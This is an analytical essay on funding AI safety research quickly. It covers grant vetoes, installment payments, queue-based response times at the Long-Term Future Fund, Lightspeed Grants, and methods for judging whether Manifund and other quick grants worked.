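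Nine outside organizations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, advised SFC on disputed grants. All of them had previously worked with SFC or received funding recommendations from it. Their opinions weren't binding, but SFC at first told Speculators and evaluators that the panel voted and could veto grants. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. On 9 September he acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delayed decisions and led to a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not facilitated some grants the evaluators recommended.

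Such a panel is defensible because an organization that sends money has to be able to refuse, and groups working in the same area may see dangers that a general evaluator misses. But those groups may also compete with the applicants for money or favor a rival strategy. SFC usually tells Speculators and evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the funders. This lets the organizations speak freely, but makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether an objection came from a competitor.

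The withdrawal in October came three days after SFF published its recommendations. SFF said it had learned of the researcher's public statements since the announcement, and called them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The Speculation Grant had already gone out, so the funders could withhold only the rest.

SFC said in its reply to the evaluator's criticism that Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May. Recommendations in that round eventually totaled about $63 million. Most Speculation Grants arrive within a month of approval, so much of the $8 million had probably reached grantees before SFC settled its objections, leaving SFC able to stop only later funding for those projects.

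A funder can avoid part of this problem by deciding what it won't support before the fast route opens. If SFF had given Speculators a final list of exclusions in April, they could have applied it in minutes. The October case is harder, because a check in April can't find a statement that someone makes or the funder first notices in October. The funder's loss then depends on how much money it has already sent.

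If a funder can end a grant over public statements, a grantee who has hired an assistant or turned down a job after the announcement can lose the rest of the money within days. Other grantees may become more careful about what they say in public, which some funders would welcome and others would see as harmful to open debate. Either way, a funder should say before the first payment whether public statements can end a grant.

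The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to have paid out little money early that it would not have paid later. In 2026, it expected to distribute about $0.5 million more than it recommended. If that gap comes from Speculation Grants that exceeded the later recommendations, which is how SFF explained a similar gap in an earlier round, the early overpayments came to less than 1% of the round. That is a small sum for getting money to projects months earlier, though it measures only how far the early grants exceeded the round's recommendations, not any harm they did.

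No funder or evaluator at Lightcone Commons can block another funder's grant, and if Lightcone refuses to send the money, the funder can still pay the project directly. This makes a late veto less likely to hold up a round, but it lets the most optimistic funder decide whether a project gets money, even if the project could do harm.

### Keeping records

The Centre for Effective Altruism kept too little information about EA Grants, its early program for small and speculative projects, to judge all of the grants later. When it looked back, some grants seemed exciting or promising and others raised concerns, but the reviewer couldn't assess a further group. The reviewer also thought that some grants had created or deepened risks without doing much good, and said that giving details would take a lot of time.

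On the day of the decision, a funder can write down most of what a later reviewer will need. Two years later, the evaluator may have left and nobody may remember what the grantee promised. Writing one page with the purpose, the amount, the evaluator's reason, any worries and the date of each payment takes about ten minutes, or less than six hours for 33 grants.

### Safeguards that take little time

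Paying in installments limits how much a funder can lose. For the six-month, $60,000 grant, suppose that 5% of such grants go wrong, that this is equally likely to happen in any month, and that the funder finds out at the end of that month. A funder that paid everything at the start can't withhold anything. If it pays half at the start and half after three months, it keeps an average of $15,000 when a grant goes wrong. If it pays monthly, it keeps an average of $25,000. Averaged over all such grants, including those that go well, two payments save $750 per grant and six monthly payments save $1,250, so two payments provide 60% of the savings of six.

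If an extra payment costs $65 in staff time and bank charges, paying the $60,000 grant in two halves is clearly worthwhile. Under the same assumptions, splitting BlueDot's average Rapid Grant of about $3,200 would save only $40, so a single payment makes more sense. A single payment also suits a grant that pays for something all at once, such as a venue.

Installments become a burden when each one requires a new decision. If the funder starts its review on the day the second half is due and takes three weeks, the researcher has to cover about $6,900. The funder should review the work a month before that date and pay on time unless it has told the grantee about a specific problem.

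Once a funder has confirmed the researcher's identity and that the payment is legal, it can send a small first payment while slower checks continue. The researcher could receive $10,000 on day 8 and the rest after the references and contract are complete. If fewer than 0.5% of grants then fell through, as at Coefficient Giving, paying $10,000 early would lose less than $50 per grant on average. Funders know less about applicants in a quick program, but even if 3% of grants fell through, the average loss would be $300, and the remaining grantees would each get a month's salary sooner.

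Some funders award prizes for finished work, which avoids the risk that a recipient won't do it. By October 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had awarded $75,000 in such prizes that year. Prizes don't help someone who needs money to start, however.

**Short reports** give the funder a reason to look at a grant again. BlueDot asks for one within 60 days of the end of the work or the grant period. That is enough for a grant of a few thousand dollars, but the report comes too late to affect any payment. If a grant is paid in two halves, the grantee can send a paragraph before the second payment saying what they have done, what has changed and what they will do next.

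Written conditions matter most when something changes. BlueDot requires written approval for material changes to the plan. By default, SFF requires grantees to release their intellectual property openly, with exceptions such as designs for tamper-evident hardware that might work less well if everyone could study them. Open release could be dangerous for a project that might produce a harmful method, so the funder and grantee need to agree on an exception before work begins.

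SFC's standard letter for companies restricts the grant to a stated purpose and requires the company to cover SFC's costs if someone brings a claim over the company's work. It includes no terms on when SFC may stop a grant partway or ask for money back. SFC could still go to court over a misused grant, but a lawsuit over a $10,000 grant can easily cost more than the grant itself.

A better agreement would list the reasons the funder may stop later payments, and promise not to reclaim money the grantee has spent as agreed. It could also guarantee one more month of pay after the funder ends a grant, except in cases of fraud or illegality. If the funder ended 5% of its $60,000 grants early, that guarantee would cost at most $500 per grant, averaged over all its grants, and would give the researcher a month to find other work.

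## Keeping to the promised date

A grant program is easiest to run quickly when few people apply. The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. By then many applicants were waiting longer than the fund had told them to expect, although its managers knew they were slow and wanted to be fast.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund fell behind

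The fund had partly chosen this growth when its new chair, Asya Bergal, introduced rolling applications in 2021. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

Staffing did not keep up. EA Funds had one full-time employee, and the fund's managers worked a few hours a week around other jobs. Under the old system they could plan for a few busy weeks per round, but rolling applications required steady hours and a separate deadline for every applicant. Usually only one manager looked at each application, so besides assigning it, Bergal had to track the deadline and give a second opinion. Managers also came and went, and applications handled by newer managers took more of the chair's time.

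In a public discussion hosted by the fund manager Linchuan Zhang in September 2023, another manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people. That staff would work roughly 2,700 hours a year, or about three hours for each of the 878 applications. Three hours is enough to judge many small grants, but it leaves no spare time when a manager falls ill or an application is complicated.

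The collapse of FTX in November 2022 made this worse. More people applied because other funding had disappeared, and each decision became harder because the fund had less to give. The fund put about 40% of the grants above its new bar on hold while it looked for donations. Zhang explained that the managers were also trying to pass these projects to other funders, and were prioritizing fundraising over replying to applicants. Reviewing applications faster would not have helped the applicants on hold, because their grants depended on new donations.

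Zhang put the median response time at about one month and the mean at two months. If half the applicants heard within 30 days and the average was 60, the slower half waited at least 90 days on average. The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically in four.

Ryan Carey, who took part in the discussion, called this a severe malfunction. One of the managers thought that was unfair after a roughly fivefold increase in volume, and someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. Carey still had the stronger argument about the website. Two months may be an ordinary wait, but people had planned around eight weeks at most. The fund could have corrected the website in minutes, while shortening the wait would have taken more staff or money. Zhang agreed that the statement was wrong and promised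 to fix it.

### The queue rule

A simple rule connects the length of the wait to the size of the pile:

open applications = arrivals per day × average wait in days

Mathematicians call this Little's law. It holds whatever order the funder reads applications in, as long as the number open stays roughly steady. The 878 applications a year come to 2.4 a day. At that rate, about 130 would be open at once with the 54-day mean that Bergal reported for the fund's whole history, and about 34 with a 14-day mean.

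Outsiders can use the rule to check a stated time. EA Funds once reported a mean of 25 days, across all its funds, for applications from the previous 90 days, and said the Long-Term Future Fund alone had more than 100 open applications. At 2.4 arrivals a day, 100 open applications imply an average wait of about 42 days. The other funds may have been quicker, but the 25-day mean may also have been too low because many slow applications were still open.

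Reading the urgent or promising applications first doesn't necessarily change the average wait, but it makes everyone else wait longer. If the average stays at 54 days and half the applicants hear within 15, the other half wait an average of at least 93. Bergal was pushing the fund to prioritize applications that looked strong at a glance. This is a sensible use of scarce hours, as long as the fund warns the other applicants to expect a longer wait.

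When applications arrive faster than the fund decides them, the backlog grows. Suppose the fund could decide 69 a month, the rate at which they arrived in 2022, and 90 a month arrived in 2023. After six months the backlog would be 126 applications larger, and a new applicant would wait about eight weeks longer. If arrivals then fell to 75 a month, the backlog would still grow by six a month. To clear the extra 126 in half a year, the fund would have to decide 96 a month, 39% more than before. A rush of a few months can therefore cause delays for a year or more, and a fund that waits for applications to slow down may never catch up.

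Waits get longer even before arrivals overtake decisions. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, applications arrive at random, take an unpredictable time to judge, and spend on average

1 / (decisions the fund can make per month − arrivals per month)

months in the queue. A fund that can make 75 decisions a month would answer in two days on average with 60 arrivals a month, in six days with 70, and in a month with 74. Real decisions take longer because evaluators wait for references and replies. But the model shows how a fund can seem to cope well until a small increase makes it slow, and why a fund that keeps every evaluator fully busy will struggle to be quick.

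### Rounds, a pause and closure

Applications did fall, to about 75 a month. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 825 applications in those 11 months. Zhang had by then joined EA Funds full-time. The fund accepted 159 applications, rejected 153 at first sight, and rejected 513 after a fuller look. Only 23% of its rejections were quick, compared with about 40% in the previous 16 months, as implied by that period's acceptance rates. The fund had raised its bar, so it rejected more applications that were fairly good, and those take nearly as long to reject as to accept. The report gives no response time for the period.

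When the Long-Term Future Fund returned to rounds in early 2025, it hoped to reset its standard for funding, show donors what their money achieved and give applicants predictable dates. The change made some people wait longer at first. The fund planned to answer all existing applicants by 1 February, but expected to move most of the promising applications into the new round, with answers by 31 March, so people with strong projects could wait two months longer than those with weak ones. The fund doesn't seem to have published whether it met these dates.

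Payments stopped for two months that summer, as described in the first section, while EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds said it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who applied on 10 May would wait at least 83 days.

Individuals had to wait even longer after the pause. The *Evaluation Process Update* on a preview copy of EA Funds' website gave priority to American and British charities and asked everyone else to allow extra time. The same page still described grants as "usually granted within 21 days". The live site may have differed, but anyone who read both statements would not have known which applied to them.

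The fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they valued more, many other funders had entered the field, and unusual grants created legal trouble for the host organization. It doesn't give slowness as a reason. Of the roughly $3.7 million left, the fund set aside three-quarters for existing applicants and similar projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It promised existing applicants an answer either way.

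When the successor fund launched, EA Funds declined to state response times until it was confident in them. It warned that early answers would be slower and promised figures in a quarterly report before the end of 2026. This was more honest than leaving an outdated promise online, but it gave applicants no timeline to plan around. By November the fund was quoting six to eight weeks.

### Lightspeed Grants

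In 2023, Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, tried to build a faster grant program called Lightspeed Grants. It opened in June with $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. The application form took one to two hours, and the program held weekly online sessions for people who tended to put off applying. Applications closed on 6 July, with answers due around the start of August. Applicants in a hurry could ask people who already held Speculation Grant budgets for an answer within 14 days.

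About 600 requests came in, totaling around $150 million. According to Habryka, everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get an early grant, and one applicant reported hearing within a week. That applicant still had no money two months later, because Lightcone had not finished the legal and financial arrangements for paying early grants.

Most of the rejections in the main round also went out on time, but the remaining applicants had to wait past the planned date of 6 August. Habryka had allowed a week for the funders to decide how much to give and which evaluators to trust with it, but he later expected this to take about three weeks, partly because Tallinn was busy with other opportunities. The number of applications had also led to administrative mistakes that delayed the process by about four days. In the meantime, he offered to tell applicants how likely they were to get money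 (over 95% for some) and to advance money to people with approved early grants.

Lightspeed gave away around $10 million, twice its original budget, and the extra money led it to reverse a few prompt rejections. Habryka later recalled that the final decisions were perhaps a week or two late. JJ Hepburn, the former head of AI Safety Support who wrote *Uncommon career advice*, remembered them as much later than expected, but still quick overall and well handled.

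In the discussion under Hepburn's post, Habryka explained why Lightspeed had not held a second round. The first had taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, plus $20,000 honorariums for five evaluators. Eight months is roughly 1,300 hours, or over two hours per application before any evaluator read it. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year (5% of what Lightspeed had given away) to keep running such rounds, and few funders wanted to pay for coordination. Open Philanthropy had said it would support only Lightcone's work on the website LessWrong, and FTX was suing Lightcone.

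Lightcone Commons charges for the same method. EA Funds lists a 2% evaluator fee on top of the 3% platform fee, so a $10 million round would bring in the $500,000 that Habryka wanted. The first Lightcone Commons round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, which would bring in $750,000 to $1.25 million before any waivers. The fees should keep the program running, but funders still have to settle their allocations before a round can finish, which is the step that delayed Lightspeed.

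### Rounds or rolling applications

Bergal thought accepting applications at any time had greatly increased the Long-Term Future Fund's impact, because it brought in projects that other funders couldn't support or would have reached too late. Hepburn thinks rounds are better for most applicants. A deadline makes procrastinators apply, and rejected applicants know when they can try again. They can also compare their proposals with those funded in the same round, without wondering whether standards have changed since last year.

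Rounds also make it easier for a funder that is short of money to promise a date. Hepburn proposes tying fundraising to rounds, so that donations and applications come in over the same 90 days and evaluators then divide a known sum among a known set of projects. A donor who pulls out or hesitates can still delay the result, as Lightspeed found, so the money should be in the account before the round opens.

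One reply to Hepburn points out that applications vary hugely in how long they take to evaluate. In a round, decisions on easy applications are held up by the hard ones, and a good project may be rejected because a reference didn't answer before the cutoff. A funder can reduce both problems by sending easy decisions early and carrying unfinished cases into the next round, provided it tells those applicants about the delay.

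Rounds also fit the same work into fewer weeks. At the estimated 2,700 hours a year, rolling applications would need about 52 hours of work a week. Three rounds a year, each with 44 days between deadline and decision, would need about 143 hours a week during those days if nobody read anything before the deadline. The fund had nine managers in mid-2023, so each would work about 16 hours a week during rounds, compared with about 6 hours every week under rolling applications. People with other jobs may find it easier to arrange the heavier weeks three times a year than to reliably keep 6 hours free every week.

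The choice between rolling applications and rounds should therefore depend mostly on whether the evaluators work full-time. A full-time team can handle rolling applications, but part-time evaluators are more likely to meet promised dates if they work in rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund combined rolling applications with part-time evaluators, which is the hardest combination to keep on schedule. One participant in the 2023 debate suggested that the fund return to rounds if it could not hire a full-time chair soon, but it did not try this until 2025.

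### Certainty or speed

Hepburn argues that certainty matters more than speed, so someone who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. Hepburn describes losing sleep over when to send another reminder to the person who would decide whether the job continued. Grant recipients told Hepburn that the experience had put them off applying again, and some had left their projects or the field. Hepburn closed AI Safety Support partly to avoid applying for grants again.

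This evidence comes from a skewed sample, as Hepburn partly acknowledges, because people with bad experiences got in touch after the closure. By contrast, respondents to EA Funds' anonymous feedback form rated processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average. But EA Funds couldn't immediately say what share of applicants had filled it in, and people who had given up on the fund may not have bothered.

Whether Hepburn's comparison holds depends on the applicant. Someone who will resign only after the grant is approved loses little by waiting 85 days, and a firm date helps them plan. For the researcher who needs $10,000 a month and has already stopped working, waiting 85 days costs about $16,400 more than waiting 35. That researcher should prefer the 35-day answer, even though it is five days late, unless those five days would make them miss something important, such as the deadline to accept a job.

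Some fund managers reply that a significant share of the most valuable grants need an answer very quickly. A guaranteed answer in 90 days doesn't help someone whose job offer expires on Friday. These managers are judging their own grants and don't say how many were urgent, but the law student whom the Future Fund approved within 24 hours is a clear example. Hepburn accepts the point and would prefer separate programs for urgent and ordinary cases, because using a single form for everyone leads to vague promises.

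In ordinary cases, a funder can both answer quickly and keep to its promised date. Hepburn wants the due date to be "embarrassingly achievable", and a funder can still answer sooner. Suppose it decides half its applications within 30 days and 95% within 100. It would miss a 30-day deadline for half its applicants, but a 100-day deadline for only one in 20. A distant deadline puts people off, as Open Philanthropy's three months did, but publishing the 30-day median alongside the 100-day deadline avoids most of this.

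### Planning for a late answer

It is safer for applicants to plan for a slow decision than for the median wait, but few funders publish how long their slower decisions take. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, the slower half of applicants waited an average of at least about three times the median, so allowing twice a funder's stated typical time is modest.

Suppose two people want to start an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they need $10,000 a month to live on, and they have saved $40,000. They apply to a fast funder and a slow one on the same day.

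| | Usual answer | Late answer | Usual payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast funder | day 30 | day 60 | day 45 | day 90 |
| Slow funder | day 60 | day 120 | day 85 | day 170 |

If both resign when they apply, their savings last 122 days. At its usual speed, even the slow funder would pay on day 85. But either funder may say no, and finding new jobs could take two months, so they have to keep $20,000 in reserve and give up on day 61 unless a funder has said yes. If the fast funder has refused and the slow one is late, they could abandon the project two months before hearing that they had won the grant.

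They can avoid this if only one of them resigns at first. The savings then have to cover $5,000 a month and a $10,000 reserve, so they last until day 182, which is 12 days after the slow funder's late payment. The project moves more slowly in the meantime, but it can continue even if one funder refuses and the other pays late.

A small early grant would let the second person join sooner. If the fast funder offers $30,000 on day 60, the pair will still have $30,000 in savings. The second person can resign that day, and they can work together until day 182 with $20,000 left for a job search. Before the resignation, they should get the offer in writing and ask when the money will arrive.

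Applying to both funders at once matters a lot here. If the applicants had waited for the fast funder to refuse them on day 60 before applying to the slow one, the slow funder's late payment would have arrived on day 230, after even the cautious plan had run out of money.

They should also set a cut-off date, as Hepburn would, and tell both funders at the start so that the slow one has a chance to meet it. EA Funds has asked people with urgent requests to state their ideal decision date and the reason for it. If the slow funder can't decide in time, it may be able to say how likely a yes is, as Habryka did for Lightspeed applicants.

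### Practices that keep dates

Having someone whose main job is to get decisions to applicants helps most. A former Long-Term Future Fund manager argued in 2023 for hiring people with more time and less expertise, and the Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead thinks that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the research and organizations they are judging. A funder can keep part-time experts for the hard questions while a full-time person handles the easy applications and reminds the experts to reply. The funder also needs a deputy for that person, because otherwise one illness will stop decisions, as one busy chair nearly did at the Long-Term Future Fund.

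Automatic reminders are not enough. The Long-Term Future Fund already had them, and someone familiar with its work observed that ignoring one deadline makes it easier to ignore the next. A commenter suggested that someone check every two weeks for applications older than about twice the median and make sure those applicants have a current estimate. EA Funds said it did some of this, and that most of its long delays had unrelated causes, such as a complicated legal question or a bug in the application tracker. Regular checks can't prevent such problems, but they can keep applicants from waiting for a date that everyone at the fund knows no longer holds.

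A fund can also use the queue rule to decide when to stop accepting applications. If it decides two applications a day and wants an average wait of 30 days, it can have about 60 open at once. When it reaches 60, it can close the form and post a reopening date. Some good projects will come up while the form is closed, but their founders will know to apply elsewhere that day instead of joining a queue that the fund can't clear in time.

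If the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected 250 of those 513 unsuccessful applications at first sight, and saved three hours on each, it would have freed 750 hours, more than a quarter of the estimated 2,700 hours a year. Some of those early rejections would have been mistakes, though a second reader could have caught many of them.

A funder should also publish the share of applicants who heard by the date it gave them, and how late the others were. The Transformative AI Fund could do this in its first quarterly report for everyone who applied in August and September 2026, including anyone still waiting, because its eight weeks had run out for all of them by the end of November.

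## Judging whether quick grants worked

A fund can answer every applicant on time and still choose the wrong projects. To show that its speed helped, it has to show that a quick grant let a project start sooner, or start at all, that the time gained mattered, and that a slower review would not have chosen better projects.

A quick decision is responsible for a whole project only if the researcher would have given up before a slower answer came. Suppose the researcher who wants $60,000 gets it from a fast funder in week two, but would have waited for a slow funder to say yes in month four. The fast grant then added about three and a half months of work. If no other funder would have paid, the grant made the project possible, but a slower yes from the same funder might have done that too.

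### What early money did for Timaeus

Timaeus began as a six-month project on how structure forms inside AI models during training. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,200 in August 2023. It announced its launch in October and received $455,000 from SFF later that fall, according to Manifund (2026). Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the first grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise could have.

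The dates fit that account. If the SFF grant would have come anyway, the regrants gained the team perhaps two to four months. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson says he thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money. In the earlier example, where a project loses 5% of its value with each month of delay, avoiding a three-month delay would save about 14% of the project's value.

The SFF grant may have depended on the regrants, and Hoogland is fairly sure that they helped. If so, the early money did more than save a few months, and SFF's later support is weak evidence that the regrantors chose well. If they had picked at random between two equally good teams, the team they picked would still have had named supporters and some early work to show SFF, and would probably have raised more than the other.

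Manifund also values its regrants to Timaeus as if they were an investment in a startup. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which got $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and divides it by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the regrants would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

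This calculation measures fundraising, and it depends heavily on the 20%, which Manifund considers conservative. Crediting Timaeus with 5% would give a 13-fold return, and 50% would give 133-fold. The bigger problem is that Manifund treats all donations in a year as one funding round, so SFF's slower $455,000 earned the same 53-fold return. A funder therefore gets no extra credit for backing Timaeus in August 2023 instead of November.

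Timaeus and its collaborators have published many papers, and the team has given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but nobody has shown how much those months mattered. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates AI research, and concludes that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. That would be true of a project whose results would otherwise arrive just too late to use, but it is hard to know in advance which projects those are.

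### Cases that funders choose themselves

In October 2023, Joel Becker gave Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of research, a smaller and in some ways more convincing case. Long, who called the grant "absolutely clutch", founded Eleos AI a year later to study whether AI systems might have welfare that matters. Manifund reports that Eleos has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

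Long might have founded Eleos without those five weeks, since other things could have influenced him during that year. But such a small grant didn't have to make much difference to be worthwhile. If Eleos does $2 million more good than it costs, raising the chance that it would exist by about 0.4 percentage points would be enough to justify the grant.

Manifund's other examples vary in how much they say about quick money.

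| Project | Regrants | What followed | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | about $37,000 | subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 | it was already running part-time |
| Neuronpedia, tools for studying the inside of AI models | $2,500 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools | it dropped the game it had first planned |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | it grew from 8 people to about 40 | it already had $2 million from larger funders |
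| Gavin Leech's 2024 overview of AI safety research | $9,000 | he published it in December 2024 | a planned version for policymakers never appeared |

Neuronpedia changed its plan from a game to the tools that made the grant a success, so the funder would have learned little about those tools by investigating the game for longer. The regrantors had in effect chosen to back a person, which they could do quickly.

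Richardson also picked three regrants that suited the program less well. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might help companies make AI more capable. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication (now AI Frontiers) run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that may have been growing too fast for its leaders' experience. Manifund's founder noticed that a grant of this kind was usually a large one from a single, very busy regrantor to an organization that already had plenty of money.

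Manifund published this list even though it depends on the goodwill of the people it criticized. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and that his earlier $190,000 grant for a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models would have been a fairer example. That test has since become standard in its subfield. Gleave still supported his grant, partly because SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. None of the three projects had failed. Manifund mostly complained that other funders could have made these grants just as well, so the review doesn't show how often quick grants go to projects that achieve nothing.

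Manifund asked an AI model to rank its regrants in hindsight, then featured the top five and the eighth in its 2026 appeal. Those six entries total about $740,000, or 14% of the money it had regranted. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a program's value because the best grants do enough good to justify all the others. That argument is reasonable if the successes are big enough and would not have happened anyway. But a program that picked at random from decent applicants would also have a few impressive grants after three years, so donors need to see what happened to the other 86% of the money.

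BlueDot Impact offers less evidence. In its account of its first 77 rapid grants, BlueDot says the program "worked" and that it was therefore expanding it, but doesn't say how many projects were finished. The grants averaged about $650 and totaled $50,000, which a few useful replications of safety research could easily justify. BlueDot also says it invited some people to apply for work they were already doing. Those people may have deserved the money, but the grants are less likely to have caused the work. BlueDot collects a short report from each grantee, so it could publish how many finished and how many say they would have paid for the computing themselves.

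### What outsiders found

Independent evaluations are rare. The most useful one, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers the fund before it became a rolling program. Sempere looked up 23 grants worth $803,650 at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
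| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations, or 17 (74%) if all six unclear ones did too. As a share of the money granted, the range is 41% to 76%. Sempere himself put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks.

He mostly relied on short web searches, and left out five further grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work, so finding nothing online is weak evidence that a grant failed. The grants also came from funding rounds, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of speed. But he observed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which is relevant to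 quick decisions because a reviewer can check past work in minutes.

*Review of past grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for the results of a $100,000 grant that EA Funds made in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system. Almost two years after the grant, the post's author found no mention of the game online. The grant's main evaluator replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant again, but that most early projects of this kind produce little. EA Funds believed the grantee had worked the promised hours. It had not paid the grant in stages, and said that agreeing on concrete criteria for each payment could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

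People in the discussion also disagreed about what counts as success. An earlier game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips had 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, but the grant's evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that the game had been worth more than $100,000.

Asking grantees directly also leaves gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects reports from two groups of grantees in their own words, but many had not replied when it came out, some because the request went to their spam folders. Grantees with good news are probably quicker to reply.

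EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports will assess impact, and asks people to judge the fund by them. It expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest. If one grant in 50 is exceptional, a sample of 23 grants like Sempere's has a 63% chance of containing none. The reports should therefore cover every grant, even if most get only one line.

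### Do grantmakers learn from their choices?

In June 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group criticized the decision-making of several large safety funders that had turned the group down. The critic had looked up the AI safety staff of five funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. None of the five seemed to score most policy applications against detailed written criteria. Rejection letters gave no scores or benchmarks, so applicants couldn't tell what would have got them funded.

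Inexperienced grantmakers have trouble learning from results in this field because the results are hard to see. A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases, but a funder of AI policy papers who counts citations still doesn't know whether the papers made a disaster less likely. The critic therefore thought that AI safety grantmakers could spend years on the job without getting much better at it.

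The critic had a stake in the matter because the group had just shut down for lack of money, but that doesn't affect whether the point about feedback is right. The survey also relied on public profiles and left out people who work on other causes at the same funders, such as a Longview grantmaker who had spent a decade in nuclear security at a traditional foundation.

A fund manager replied to the critic that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that a part-timer takes as long to assess as a full-time employee but does a fraction of the work. One grantmaker worried that applicants would chase published targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another reader thought funders could assess advocacy in much more detail than the critic implied. The critic agreed that this was possible with deliberate effort, for instance by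 counting a group's edits to bills.

Coefficient Giving says in a later recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that its staff have learned for over a decade from watching what their grants did or didn't achieve, with private access to information about grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead instead values experience doing the kind of work the fund supports, and so prefers part-time grantmakers.

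Private information is a real advantage, and some of the most useful policy work probably can't be public. But a funder can't learn from a grantee's success what would have happened without the grant, or what became of the people it refused. Hiring people from traditional foundations could improve budgets, criteria and record-keeping, but it wouldn't solve that problem either. Grantmakers of either background would learn more if they wrote down a forecast for each grant, such as a 40% chance that a funded benchmark comes out within a year, and checked it later.

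### Reviewing 40 decisions again

A fund can test whether a slower review would choose differently by running one on a sample of its past decisions. Suppose it made 200 quick decisions in a year, 50 of them grants. It draws 40 of the 200 at random, hides the outcomes, and gives the applications to a second panel that has a month to call references and consult specialists. The panel should see only what was known at the time of the original decision.

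Two slow panels would also sometimes disagree with each other, so the fund first needs to measure how often by sending some applications to both. Suppose they disagree on 15%. If the quick decisions are as reliable as a slow panel's, the second panel should reverse about 6 of the 40 quick decisions. There would be only a 3% chance of 11 or more reversals, so the fund could treat that many as a warning.

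| Share of quick decisions a slow panel would reverse | Chance of at least 11 reversals in 40 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 3% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 33% | 82% |
| 40% | 96% |

The test would therefore reliably detect a problem only if the slow panel would reverse about a third of quick decisions. That is 18 percentage points above the normal disagreement, or 36 extra reversals in 200 decisions. If a fund's true reversal rate were 25%, the test would miss the problem more often than not. Reviewing 200 decisions would lower the detectable difference to about 7 points, at five times the cost.

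Reviewing 40 applications for five hours each at $100 an hour costs $20,000. If the 50 grants average $30,000, that is 1.3% of the money awarded. This is affordable by the standard of commenters on the video game grant, who suggested spending at least 2% of a fund's budget on evaluation.

The test might well show that slower review changes few decisions. SoGive, which advises donors, found in its first open grant round that video calls barely changed its evaluations, and it planned a lighter process for the next round. But reversals alone don't show which panel was right. About 10 of the 40 applications would have received grants, and the slow panel might have refused three of those. Three projects are too few to compare with the others, so the fund would have to repeat the test for several years and track how the disputed projects turned out. It could also fund a few applications that only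 the slow panel liked.

### Following the people it refused

Refused applicants can show whether the fund's money was necessary. After a year, the fund could ask all 150 whether they did the project, when they started and who paid. Suppose 90 answer and 45 of them went ahead. That is half of those who replied, but the share of all 150 could be from 30% to 70%, depending on the 60 who didn't reply. The fund should also search for public work by people who don't reply. A short form sent automatically, with a few random checks on the answers, would keep the cost down.

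The most useful refusals to study are the narrow ones. The Long-Term Future Fund knew which applications were close to the funding line, since Zhang explains that it based its fictionalized examples on them. Reviewers' scores are so noisy that luck largely decides which of these projects get funded. If the funded projects are doing much better than the refused ones a year later, the grants are probably the reason.

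With 30 projects on each side, this comparison would also detect only large effects. If 20% of the refused projects produced something useful, about 55% of the funded ones would have to do so for the fund to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison also does not measure the value of outstanding projects far above the line, which may account for most of the fund's value.

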